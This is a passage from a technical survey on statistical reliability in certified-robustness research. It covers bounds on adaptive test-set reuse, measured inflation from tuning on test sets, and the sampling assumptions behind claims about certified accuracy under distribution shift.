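$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

inputs. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so the main cost comes from the number of times the open score is misleading. The open set is normally the training set. If networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, the budget disappears quickly, but the theorem also allows researchers to use separate validation images instead.

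The constants in the proof are very large. For 300 networks, estimates accurate to within 2 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 39 million hidden images. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a test set of 10,000.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine learning competitions, is simpler. It keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new submission beats the record by more than a step η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old record. Let $R_t$ be the published error after t submissions, and $R^*_t$ the lowest true error among them. Then, for any a > 0,

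$$P\big[\,|R^*_t - R_t| > a + \eta\,\big] \le \exp\!\left(-2a^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

The proof counts possible histories, as in the union bound above. An error between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, so a history has a few record-breaking rounds and many uninformative ones. This leaves far fewer possible networks. With the best choice of η, the error after k submissions is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. For 10,000 images, the bound gives a margin of about 16 points after 300 submissions and 19 after a million. These margins are too wide to confirm a half-point improvement, but they barely depend on the number of submissions.

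The Ladder performed much better in experiments than its bound guarantees. Blum and Hardt ran a version of the voting attack, adapted to the Ladder, against a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The published score stayed within the range expected from the best of k random guesses. They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings for 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, and the top ten hardly changed.

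Instead of using a fixed step, the variant of the Ladder in these experiments publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference between the two models. If two networks differ on 800 of 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.28 points, so MTL-IBP's 0.31-point lead over SABR would be just large enough to publish.

No method can reduce the error below order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, even for a fixed list. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks like $1/n^{0.4}$ instead of $1/n^{1/3}$. Competitors with several accounts weaken the protection, because each account has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a two-class competition with $M$ accounts needs roughly $M/a^3$ test inputs to keep the error within $a$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Research groups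 that each follow their own best score but read one another's results are in a similar position to competitors with several accounts.

Nobody can enforce either algorithm on CIFAR-10, because its test labels are public. But Blum and Hardt note that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. This could explain why reuse often biases the estimate less than it would in the worst case. The explanation is weaker for certified training, because papers publish exact scores for many settings and readers can learn from all of them.

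### Similar networks and many classes

The union bound, Thresholdout and the Ladder require only a score between 0 and 1 for each test input. Certified accuracy is an average of such scores, so all three apply unchanged. They also apply to the average certified radius once it is divided by the largest radius the certifier can return.

Mania and colleagues prove a bound for scores of exactly 0 or 1, which again include certified accuracy. It improves on the union bound when networks tend to succeed and fail on the same inputs. Let $N_\eta$ be the number of reference models needed so that every network on the list agrees with suitable reference models on at least a share η of the population. For a fixed list of k networks, the probability that any score is wrong by t or more is at most

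$$2N_\eta\, e^{-nt^2/2} + 2k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{nt}{4}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{t}{4(1-\eta)}\Big)\right).$$

The first term covers errors in the reference models' scores. The second covers the differences between the networks and the reference models, and becomes small as η approaches 1.

They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Under an ordinary union bound, about 257,000 models of typical accuracy can be tested on the 50,000 validation images before the chance of any score being off by a full point exceeds 5%. Accounting for this similarity raises that number about fourfold. But the margin depends on the number of models, k, only through its logarithm, so replacing 300 networks with 75 in the earlier example would reduce it only from 2.2 points to 2.0.

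When a test set is reused adaptively, similarity between the networks could reduce the growth of the bias from $\sqrt{k}$ to $k^{1/4}$, but the condition for this is demanding. With 300 rounds and 10,000 images, every network that could have arisen would have to agree with reference models on about 99.9% of inputs. Even then, the guaranteed margin would be 26 points.

Different networks' certified results on the same images may also be less similar than their ordinary results. Le and Cao's two most different MNIST networks had certified scores 83 points apart on the same 100 images, so their results matched on at most 17 of them. Results are probably much more similar between networks from certified training, since their scores vary far less between seeds.

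The number of classes can also limit overfitting. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, study an analyst who initially knows nothing about the labels, so that each of m classes is equally likely. After k submissions, the best test accuracy is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{1}{m} + O\!\left(\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{nm}},\ \frac{k\ln n}{n}\right\}\right).$$

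"The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse" gives an efficient attack that achieves a bias of order $\sqrt{k/(nm^2)}$, where $k$ is the number of classifiers scored, $n$ is the size of the test set and $m$ is the number of classes. If the constant stays the same, this bias is a fifth as large with ten classes as with two. Random guesses are rarely right when there are many classes, so each reported score reveals less about the correct labels.

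A good starting model removes much of this protection. On ImageNet, Feldman and colleagues let the attacker concentrate on the images an existing model was least confident about, or choose only among the labels that model ranked highest. Choosing between the top two labels reduces the number of classes from 1,000 to two. Their best attack still gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions.

Unlike the other bounds, this one depends on scoring a prediction as right when it matches the label. Certified success also requires the right label, so an analyst who had to guess the labels would face the same difficulty. But many failures in certified training occur on images that the network labels correctly. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 in the 2026 verification competition, such failures made up 17.5% of the test set. On those images, the only uncertainty is whether the certifier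 will find a proof, which has two possible outcomes however many classes there are. The multi-class result therefore does not clearly protect against tuning that happens to make these particular test images easier to certify.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

The Ladder works because only a new record reveals anything. If a benchmark reports several scores, however, a model can set a record in many ways. Allouah and Duchi study benchmarks with d criteria, each a score between 0 and 1 per input. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses how to weight the criteria. The benchmark then reports the best weighted score so far, using a hidden test set. Let $n_\star$ be the smallest test set with which some method can keep all k reports accurate to within a fixed error. Then, for some constant C,

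$$n_\star = \begin{cases}\Theta_d(\log k) & \text{for every fixed } d,\\[2pt] \Theta(\sqrt{k}) & \text{when } d \ge C\log k.\end{cases}$$

The symbol Θ means "grows in proportion to", and the subscript d means that the constant may depend on the number of criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set grows as slowly as for a list chosen in advance. With a multiple of log k criteria, which is only slightly more, it grows as fast as if the benchmark had to score every model accurately and not only the best one. They call this abrupt change a phase transition.

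If three models have errors of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria, each can become the new winner under some weighting. With equal weights, the second beats the first by 0.1. With all the weight on the second criterion, the third beats both of the others by at least 0.3. Frontier capacity is the greatest number of models that can become winners in turn, each by at least a set margin. It can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, d, so about log k criteria are enough for all k submissions to be winners. A developer can then design every submission so that it is sure to win under a known weighting, and each reported score gives the developer new information about the test set.

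Allouah and Duchi tested a voting attack on four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their random submissions sent each question to one of two existing models, and the final submission followed a majority vote among the more promising of these submissions. When the benchmark revealed an overall score only if it set a new record, the final submission falsely came first in 49% of trials on average. When the benchmark revealed the separate scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all criteria, the figure was 95%. The final submission never came first on held-out questions. Because these attacks were deliberate, they don't show how often ordinary development has this effect.

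Applying the theorem to certified training requires some inference, since the experiments concern language models. Papers on certified training usually report clean and certified accuracy, which readers weight differently. Both give each input a score of 0 or 1, so the theorem applies with d = 2. Because d is fixed, the required test set still grows only like log k, and reporting both accuracies does not by itself cause the jump to $\sqrt{k}$.

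The second criterion increases the constant. For a margin of one percentage point, the frontier capacity is 101 with a single score and 201 with two scores that users compare separately. If users may choose any weighting of the two, the paper's general bound allows up to 10,201.

The log k result also describes the best available method, which hides the test set and controls what it releases. Published results on CIFAR-10 lack this protection, and in that setting the voting attack produces a bias of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ using only certified accuracy.

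Many papers report more than two criteria, such as accuracy under attack and certified accuracy at several radii ε. For k = 300 submissions, ln k is about 5.7, but the theorem does not specify C, so it is unclear whether seven criteria would be few or many. However, a network's certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. This rules out many combinations of scores, so the frontier capacity for such results is probably well below the worst case.

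## Evidence on test-set tuning in robustness research

Kaulen and colleagues tried to measure how much test-set tuning inflates scores in certified training. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation from such tuning more precisely, but only for ordinary accuracy.

### How researchers tune

Researchers must set a dozen or more hyperparameters before each certified training run, such as the learning rate and the weight of the worst-case loss. Textbooks recommend comparing settings on a validation set, separate from the training and test images. Kaulen and colleagues report that tuning on the test set itself is "seemingly common" in certified training. One of their examples is the CTBENCH benchmark of Mao and colleagues, which used a grid search of up to 250 evaluations. Most papers in the field do not disclose how the networks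 were tuned.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no official validation set. Researchers who hold out some training images for validation train on fewer images and cannot choose the settings that happen to suit the test images, so their results look worse than results tuned on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues call test-set tuning "clearly problematic", but they used it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

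Test-set tuning also happens outside certified training. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used software library, keeps whichever version of the network scores best on the images that researchers also use for their final results. The RobustBench leaderboard uses the public CIFAR-10 test images, so its organisers cannot stop entrants from tuning on them. When to stop training matters a lot for networks trained to resist attacks, because their accuracy under attack often peaks partway through training and then falls by several points. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that choosing the stopping point on held-out training images loses little accuracy compared with choosing it on the test set.

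### Validation tuning in certified training

For each training method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches of 100 trials each. Each trial trained a network with one combination of settings, then measured its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy under fast certification. The first ten trials of each search used random settings. The rest used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings with a statistical model fitted to the earlier scores. About 270 of the 300 trials therefore depended on earlier test scores.

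The searches produced a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one kind of accuracy without being worse on the other. Kaulen and colleagues then ran complete verification on the networks in the front, or on representatives when several had almost the same scores.

To find out how much test-set tuning inflates the results, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set of 10,000 images, a random 20% of the training set. They then compared the validation-tuned fronts with the test-tuned ones on the test images. At ε = 2/255, the test-tuned fronts strictly dominated in every case, meaning that for each validation-tuned network, some test-tuned network was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. At ε = 8/255, the test-tuned fronts were almost always ahead. They conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated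 performance".

The results do not show that the overestimate was large. Test-set tuning selects networks for their test scores, so test-tuned networks would tend to score higher even if the bias were only a tenth of a point. Kaulen and colleagues plot the fronts but do not state the size of the gap.

The validation-tuned networks probably also had less training data. Holding out 10,000 images left 40,000 for training, and the paper does not mention retraining the chosen networks on all 50,000. In the main study, the networks on the fronts came straight from the search, and the validation experiment followed the same set-up. The documentation of *CTRAIN*, the RWTH Aachen University software library behind the study, includes a similar example that tunes on a validation set, loads the chosen network and tests it without retraining. The example makes retraining less likely, though it is not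 a record of the paper's own runs.

Training on a fifth less data could easily produce a visible gap. Suppose certified error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-0.1}$, where N is the number of training images. Going from 50,000 images to 40,000 would then raise a certified error of 36% to 36.8%. The real relationship may be stronger or weaker, but a gap of this size could arise without test-set bias.

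It is also uncertain how far the experiment applies to earlier papers. It used automated searches of 300 trials, whereas most earlier researchers tuned by hand, probably with fewer trials. With fewer trials, luck raises the best score less, so the bias in those papers may have been smaller.

The history of MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 gives some indirect evidence. The table shows the highest certified accuracy that each group lists for it.

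| Source | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | 63.24% | 35.44% |
| Mao and colleagues | 64.41% | 35.41% |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 64.61% | 35.74% |

All three groups used the same test images. Kaulen and colleagues used those images to guide their 300 trials, which raised the best earlier figures by 0.20 and 0.30 points. These gains include any real improvement, so the search probably added little bias beyond that already in the earlier figures. However, Kaulen and colleagues trained on larger batches of images, which they had found to hurt certified training, and this could have hidden some of the bias.

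### Separating the two effects

One additional search would show how much of the gap comes from test-set tuning and how much from the smaller training set.

| Search | Training images | Images that guide the search |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 10,000 validation images |
| B | 40,000 | 10,000 test images |
| C | 50,000 | 10,000 test images |

Kaulen and colleagues compared A with C, which differ in both test-set tuning and the number of training images. The difference in test scores between A and B would estimate the bias from test-set tuning, and the difference between B and C would show the effect of the extra training images. For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, the original search took 237 hours, in addition to the 208 hours for complete verification with the 100-second limit. Search B would take about as long. Scores can differ between searches by chance, so researchers would need to repeat both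 A and B several times.

A check that takes less compute would use only the 300 networks from search A, with no further training. Researchers could score them all on the test images with a fast certifier, then select the network with the highest validation score and the one with the highest test score. The difference between these two networks' test scores would show the bias from the final choice. This check would miss any bias that builds up when test scores guide the search itself, which only search B could measure.

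For a published result, the simplest remedy is to choose the settings on validation images, retrain on all 50,000 training images and certify once on the test set. The best settings for 40,000 images may differ slightly from the best for 50,000, but this is likely to lower certified accuracy less than losing a fifth of the training data would.

### 36,000 networks

Fregonara and colleagues applied the paired design from the less demanding check to ordinary accuracy. They trained 36,000 networks on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small artificial data set), and the language tasks RTE (whether one text implies another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For each benchmark, they used eight architectures, with 30 runs per architecture and 30 random combinations of settings per run.

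For each CIFAR-10 run, they pooled all 60,000 images and drew 60,000 training examples with replacement. This left out about 22,000 images, which they divided at random into validation and test sets of about 11,000 each. They trained 30 networks, then selected the one with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy. Both selections came from the same 30 networks, so training set size could not affect the comparison.

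The design also gives an unbiased estimate of the inflation. The test set is a randomly chosen half of the left-out images, so the two winners are equally good on average in the population. Any average difference between their test scores must come from using the test images to choose one of them.

On CIFAR-10, the average inflation was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the architecture. Inflation was zero in 48% of runs, nearly always because the same network was best on both sets. It was larger on the smaller benchmarks, as the next table shows. The table's last two columns compare the average inflation with the binomial standard error of a single network's accuracy, calculated from the reported accuracies and test set sizes.

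| Benchmark | Test examples | Inflation by architecture | Average inflation | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 points | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 points | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 points | 1.28 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 points | 1.13 | 1.80 | 0.63 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 points | 1.80 | 2.07 | 0.87 |

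The inflation varies fifteenfold between benchmarks, but it is always between about 0.5 and 1 standard errors. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences in test-set size and in how close the accuracy is to 100%.

Fregonara and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 winners on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images collected in a similar way. The validation-tuned networks averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the advantage from test-set tuning disappeared on new images. Picking winners directly on CIFAR-10.1 raised the average to 86.55%, about 0.4 points above the validation-tuned networks. This gain is again about half a standard error, which is almost 0.8 points for 2,000 images.

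Fregonara and colleagues stress that the inflation from test-set tuning on CIFAR-10 is only about half the standard deviation between runs. This comparison makes the inflation sound more harmless than it is, because averaging over more runs reduces the random differences between them but not the bias from tuning.

### When rankings survive

Test-set tuning hardly changed the rankings when Fregonara and colleagues applied it to every architecture. The order stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks. On the other two, one neighbouring pair swapped places, and the two architectures differed by much less than the variation between runs. The top architecture was the same on all five.

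Uneven tuning had a larger effect. When one architecture was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 architectures overtook a rival. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit of leaderboards for predicting drug properties, in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks.

The stable ranking on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that test-set tuning is harmless there. The architectures' accuracies ranged from 92.3% to 95.4%, so only one overtook a rival even in the unfair comparison. Certified training methods are often much closer together; for example, MTL-IBP leads SABR by 0.31 points at ε = 8/255.

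Rankings also held up because every architecture got the same 30 trials per run. In certified training, by contrast, researchers have often tuned their own methods more carefully than older ones. Mao and colleagues found that the claimed advantage of recent methods shrank considerably once they tuned the older methods well and gave them the same training schedule. Kaulen and colleagues then used a new search to improve CROWN-IBP, one of the older methods, further. At ε = 2/255, they found a network with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with the 67.60% and 57.11% that Mao and colleagues had reported.

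The 3.8-point gain in certified accuracy is well above the roughly 1.4 points that luck could add, on average, to the best of 300 equally good networks. Under-tuned baselines have therefore probably distorted some comparisons more than test-set tuning has.

### Why adaptive search may do worse

Fregonara and colleagues used random search because the published examples of test-set tuning they had found also involved trying settings independently. Earlier scores do not influence which settings random search tries next, so the test images affect only the final choice. They acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation or repeated tuning by hand could produce a larger bias.

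One reason is that Bayesian optimisation concentrates on settings that have already scored well, so it can produce dozens of almost equally good networks, and the choice among them depends more on luck. Random search often produces one network that is clearly best, which explains why the same network so often scored highest on both halves of the left-out CIFAR-10 images.

Test scores could also carry information from one trial to the next, as in the voting attack, but the effect is probably much weaker here. The voting attack can change the label of each image separately, while the search by Kaulen and colleagues adjusted 14 settings for MTL-IBP, none of which refers to a particular image. A change in the learning rate, for example, alters the whole network, so luck on particular images may not carry over to the next trial.

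There is some evidence that longer searches do not greatly increase the bias. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D network with 100 random trials and 10,000 test examples, and the inflation was still small compared with the variation between runs. Mania and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 networks from a large random hyperparameter search and a large architecture search. As with the ImageNet models, the networks mostly got the same images right, which Mania and colleagues believe limited the overfitting. Neither study measured certified accuracy.

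### Earlier replications

Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues had already looked for the effect of years of test-set reuse. In 2018 they collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and in 2019 they did the same for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

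"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drops in accuracy on its new test sets mainly to slightly harder images. If researchers had gradually fitted their networks to the old test sets, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, because they were developed after those sets had been reused the most. Instead, the ranking of the networks stayed nearly the same, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

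The results of Fregonara and colleagues support this explanation. Their validation-tuned networks averaged 93.9% on the left-out CIFAR-10 images and 86.2% on CIFAR-10.1, one of the test sets from the replication. Nobody had used the left-out images to choose the settings, so test-set tuning cannot explain the 7.7-point drop. The best architecture led the weakest by 3.0 points on the left-out images and by 5.0 on CIFAR-10.1, which matches the pattern Recht and colleagues found.

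Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where competitors see their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers keep another part hidden. Comparing the two scores usually avoids the problem of changed data, because both parts come from the same collection. The visible scores predicted the hidden rankings well, even in competitions with thousands of teams. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that this result deeply surprised them. They now consider leaked test data a bigger danger than overfitting through reuse.

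*OODRobustBench* (2023), by Lin Li and colleagues, measured the accuracy under attack of 706 robust networks on changed data, including CIFAR-10.1. Accuracy fell, but the networks that did better on the original images generally also did better on the new ones. This suggests that the rankings are informative, although a bias of half a point could easily go unnoticed in a correlation across hundreds of networks.

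### A rough estimate for certified accuracy

The ratios from Fregonara and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the inflation in certified accuracy. On 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.48 points for a certified accuracy of 35% or 64%, about twice that for their CIFAR-10 networks. If the inflation is again between half and one standard error, choosing the best of 30 random settings on the test set would add about 0.25 to 0.45 points. With 300 random trials, the largest chance error would be about 40% larger, so the inflation would be roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points.

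The inflation could be higher if the search were adaptive or if the networks differed more in which images they can certify. It would be lower if the networks differed greatly in real quality, because luck would then less often determine which one scored highest. Even the low end of the range is close to MTL-IBP's lead over SABR. Tuning one method on the test set and an equally good rival on validation images could therefore produce a lead of that size.

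Kaulen and colleagues have published 145 networks from their Pareto fronts as *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, so anyone can test them on new images. Complete verification takes an average of 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, which would come to about 26 hours per network for the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1. Certified accuracy would probably fall because these images are harder, so the drop alone would not measure the bias from test-set tuning. Researchers would also need comparison networks trained on the same amount of data but tuned without the original test images. If test-set tuning inflates the scores, the test-tuned networks' lead over the others should shrink on CIFAR-10.1.

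A single pair of networks would not be enough to detect a bias of half a point. If the two networks differed on 8% of the 2,000 images, the standard error of the lead would be 0.63 points. Fregonara and colleagues could detect much smaller effects because they averaged over 240 pairs per benchmark. A study of certified accuracy would need either many pairs or more new images.

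## Sampling assumptions behind a claim about deployed systems

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard network from the 2026 verification competition had a certified risk of 33.96% at ε = 2/255, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 34.7%. A company that builds a product on this network might tell customers that at most 34.7% of attacked inputs will fail in use. In general form, the claim is that at most a share r of attacked inputs will fail, where r is an upper confidence limit on certified risk. Even if every certificate is correct, the claim needs six premises:

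1. The test inputs come from the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of unperturbed inputs that the system meets in use.
2. The test inputs are independent of one another.
3. The developers fixed the network before anyone drew the test inputs.
4. The test labels are right.
5. The attacker stays within the threat model.
6. Chance, not the attacker, picks the input that the attacker perturbs.

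No certifier can check these premises, and papers often leave them unstated. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose a less compute-intensive substitute for smoothing certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, but they state explicitly that the unperturbed inputs must follow the deployment distribution and that the attacker must not control that distribution. They also warn that the error rate can exceed the promised limit in rare classes.

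Choosing the network on the test set makes r too low. Separately, if the company retrains or compresses the network after release, or changes how it resizes images, customers are using a different classifier. The old r does not apply to the new classifier, and getting a new r requires certifying that classifier on a suitable test set.

### Changes in the mix of inputs

The simplest distribution shift is a change in how common each class is. The table describes a hypothetical roadside camera with a test set of 10,000 images.

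| Class | Test images | Certified accuracy | Share of test set | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 6,000 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Bicycles | 3,500 | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Pedestrians | 500 | 20% | 5% | 50% |

Certified accuracy on the test set is 51%. To estimate it for the deployment distribution, multiply each class's certified accuracy $\hat A_k$ by its share in use $w_k$ and add the results. This gives 12 + 12 + 10 = 34%, so certified risk rises from 49% to 66% although neither the network nor the certifier has changed. With $n_k$ test images in class k, the standard error of the new estimate is

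$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,\hat A_k(1-\hat A_k)}{n_k}}.$$

The 95% margin grows from 1.0 to 1.8 points, mainly because only 500 images of pedestrians now determine half of the estimate. The estimate is about as precise as one from 2,560 images drawn directly from the deployment distribution. Another 1,500 images of pedestrians would bring the margin back to 1.0 points.

If the company does not know how common each class is in deployment, certified accuracy there could be anywhere between 20% and 60%. A claim that holds for every mix of classes has to use the worst class, where certified risk is 80% before allowing for sampling error.

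Reweighting also assumes that the images within each class stay the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters, although it deals with ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. It certifies the precision (the share of answers that are right) of classifiers that may decline to answer. One of its data sets, CLINC, contains requests to a digital assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set.

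When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact shares restored it to 93.5%, but the classifier answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting cannot help if the requests look the same as before but the right answers have changed. When such a change had 5% severity, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated classifier stopped answering. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

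### Changes in the images themselves

Fog, a new camera or a new hospital changes the images within each class. A certificate for a foggy image is as valid as any other, but the share of images that receive one may fall.

The broadest measurements are of accuracy under attack. In *OODRobustBench*, Li and colleagues tested robust networks on 23 kinds of changed data, including new collections of images and 15 types of corruption such as blur and snow. Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and by 27 points for comparable ImageNet networks. Fog lowered the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy under attack by 30 points, and reduced contrast lowered it by 32. The network with the highest accuracy under attack on the original images dropped from 70.7% to 44.4%.

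Certified accuracy on the changed images cannot exceed these figures. Individual networks can also do much worse than the average. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy under attack by 9 points on average, but by 46 points for one network that ranked 22nd on the original images.

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of training networks for randomized smoothing. They measured the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The average radius fell by up to 54% at the highest severity on CIFAR-10 images with fog, frost, snow or altered brightness or contrast. The networks did much better on images with noise and other fine-grained corruptions, perhaps because all three methods train on images with added Gaussian noise. Sun and colleagues argue that the foggy images were not just too hard to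 classify, since networks trained for empirical robustness stayed accurate on them.

The loss is sometimes smaller. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained smoothed classifiers on three of four picture styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. The average certified radius fell by only about 6%. When they trained on tissue images from several hospitals and tested on images from another, certified accuracy fell about four times as much as it had between picture styles.

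Experiments with attacks show that ordinary accuracy can be a poor indicator of how much robustness is lost on new data. On images from a hospital not used for training, the accuracy of one adversarially trained network fell by only 4 points without perturbations, from 95.3% to 91.4%, but by 22 points under attack, from 83.3% to 61.0%. On wildlife photographs from unseen camera locations, accuracy under attack fell from 52.85% to 3.96%. Visual similarity did not predict the loss either. Photographs were the least similar to the other three styles by the usual measure, yet the average certified radius was larger on unseen photographs than on the styles used for training.

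Le and Cao urge people who verify networks to use large, diverse and unseen data sets. For a claim about deployment, diversity matters more than size, because a larger sample from the original test population only makes the estimate of certified risk in that population more precise. The claim requires an estimate for the population the system encounters in deployment.

### Certificates that cover a bounded shift

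If someone can limit how far the distribution will move, a proof can cover the move in advance. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measure the move by the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance by which inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their classifier adds random noise to each input once and classifies the result. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and $\ell_2$ distance, its accuracy on the old distribution D and on the new one D′ satisfies

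$$|\text{Acc}(D) - \text{Acc}(D')| \le \psi(W), \qquad \psi(W) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The proof pairs each old input with a new one so that the average distance within pairs is W. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their noisy versions overlap enough that the chance of a right answer differs by at most ψ(d). Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d) over the pairs is at most ψ(W), which gives the result.

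With σ = 0.5, an average move of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 8.0 percentage points, and an average move of 0.5 lowers it by at most 38.3. Kumar and colleagues get a guaranteed accuracy for D′ by subtracting ψ(W) from a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on accuracy for D.

The theorem depends only on the average size of the changes to the images, whether natural or malicious. An attacker could leave nine images in ten unchanged and change the tenth by 1.0, for an average of 0.1. A certificate with a fixed radius of 0.1 would not cover that tenth image. But the theorem's guarantee covers only overall accuracy, not individual predictions.

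The same idea works for colour changes, with distance measured by the strength of the change. One version keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and has a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 however strongly the colours shift.

Kumar and colleagues set the distance between inputs with different labels to infinity, so any change in class shares makes W infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. An analyst can reweight the classes first and apply the theorem to the remaining shift. Finding W is harder. An engineer may be able to bound how much a camera's colours will drift, but nobody knows the Wasserstein distance to the images from a hospital that has not yet supplied any. Estimates of W from samples are also very imprecise for data with thousands of dimensions.

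*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar guarantee without added noise. It uses a verifier to prove a limit on how fast the network's loss can change as the input moves, then bounds the risk after a shift of limited Wasserstein distance. The bound assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Limits of this kind on the loss's rate of change become extremely large for deep networks, as Kumar and colleagues note about earlier bounds of this type.

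### Dependent test inputs

Near-duplicate images and frames from one video break the second premise. For n test inputs in clusters of m, with correlation ρ between the results of two inputs in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the measured certified accuracy. The table applies the formula to 10,000 frames from 100 video clips of 100 frames each, with a certified accuracy of 50%.

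| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 917 | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 198 | 7.0 points |
| 0.9 | 111 | 9.3 points |

At ρ = 0.5, extra frames from these 100 clips could never raise the effective sample size above 200, but 100 new clips would double it. Researchers can estimate ρ from pairs of frames from the same clip. If certified accuracy is 50% and both frames are certified correct in 40% of pairs, ρ is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.6. A simpler method is to compute certified accuracy for each clip and treat the clips as the sample.

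Repeated noisy copies of one image have the same effect. The certificates of Kumar and colleagues use 100,000 samples, but CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so some samples must share an image. If the samples are ten noisy copies of each of the 10,000 test images, and the correlation between copies of the same image is 0.8, they are equivalent to about 12,200 independent samples. A confidence limit for the population would then have to be almost three times as far from the estimate as it would be with 100,000 independent samples. Treating all 100,000 as independent is valid if the claim concerns only those test images and the program picks an image at random for each sample.

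Duplicates across the training and test sets bias the estimate, because networks tend to do better on images they have trained on. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found in 2019 that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. If certified accuracy were 25 points higher on those images than on the rest, the duplicates would raise the overall figure by 0.8 points.

### Wrong labels and unexpected attacks

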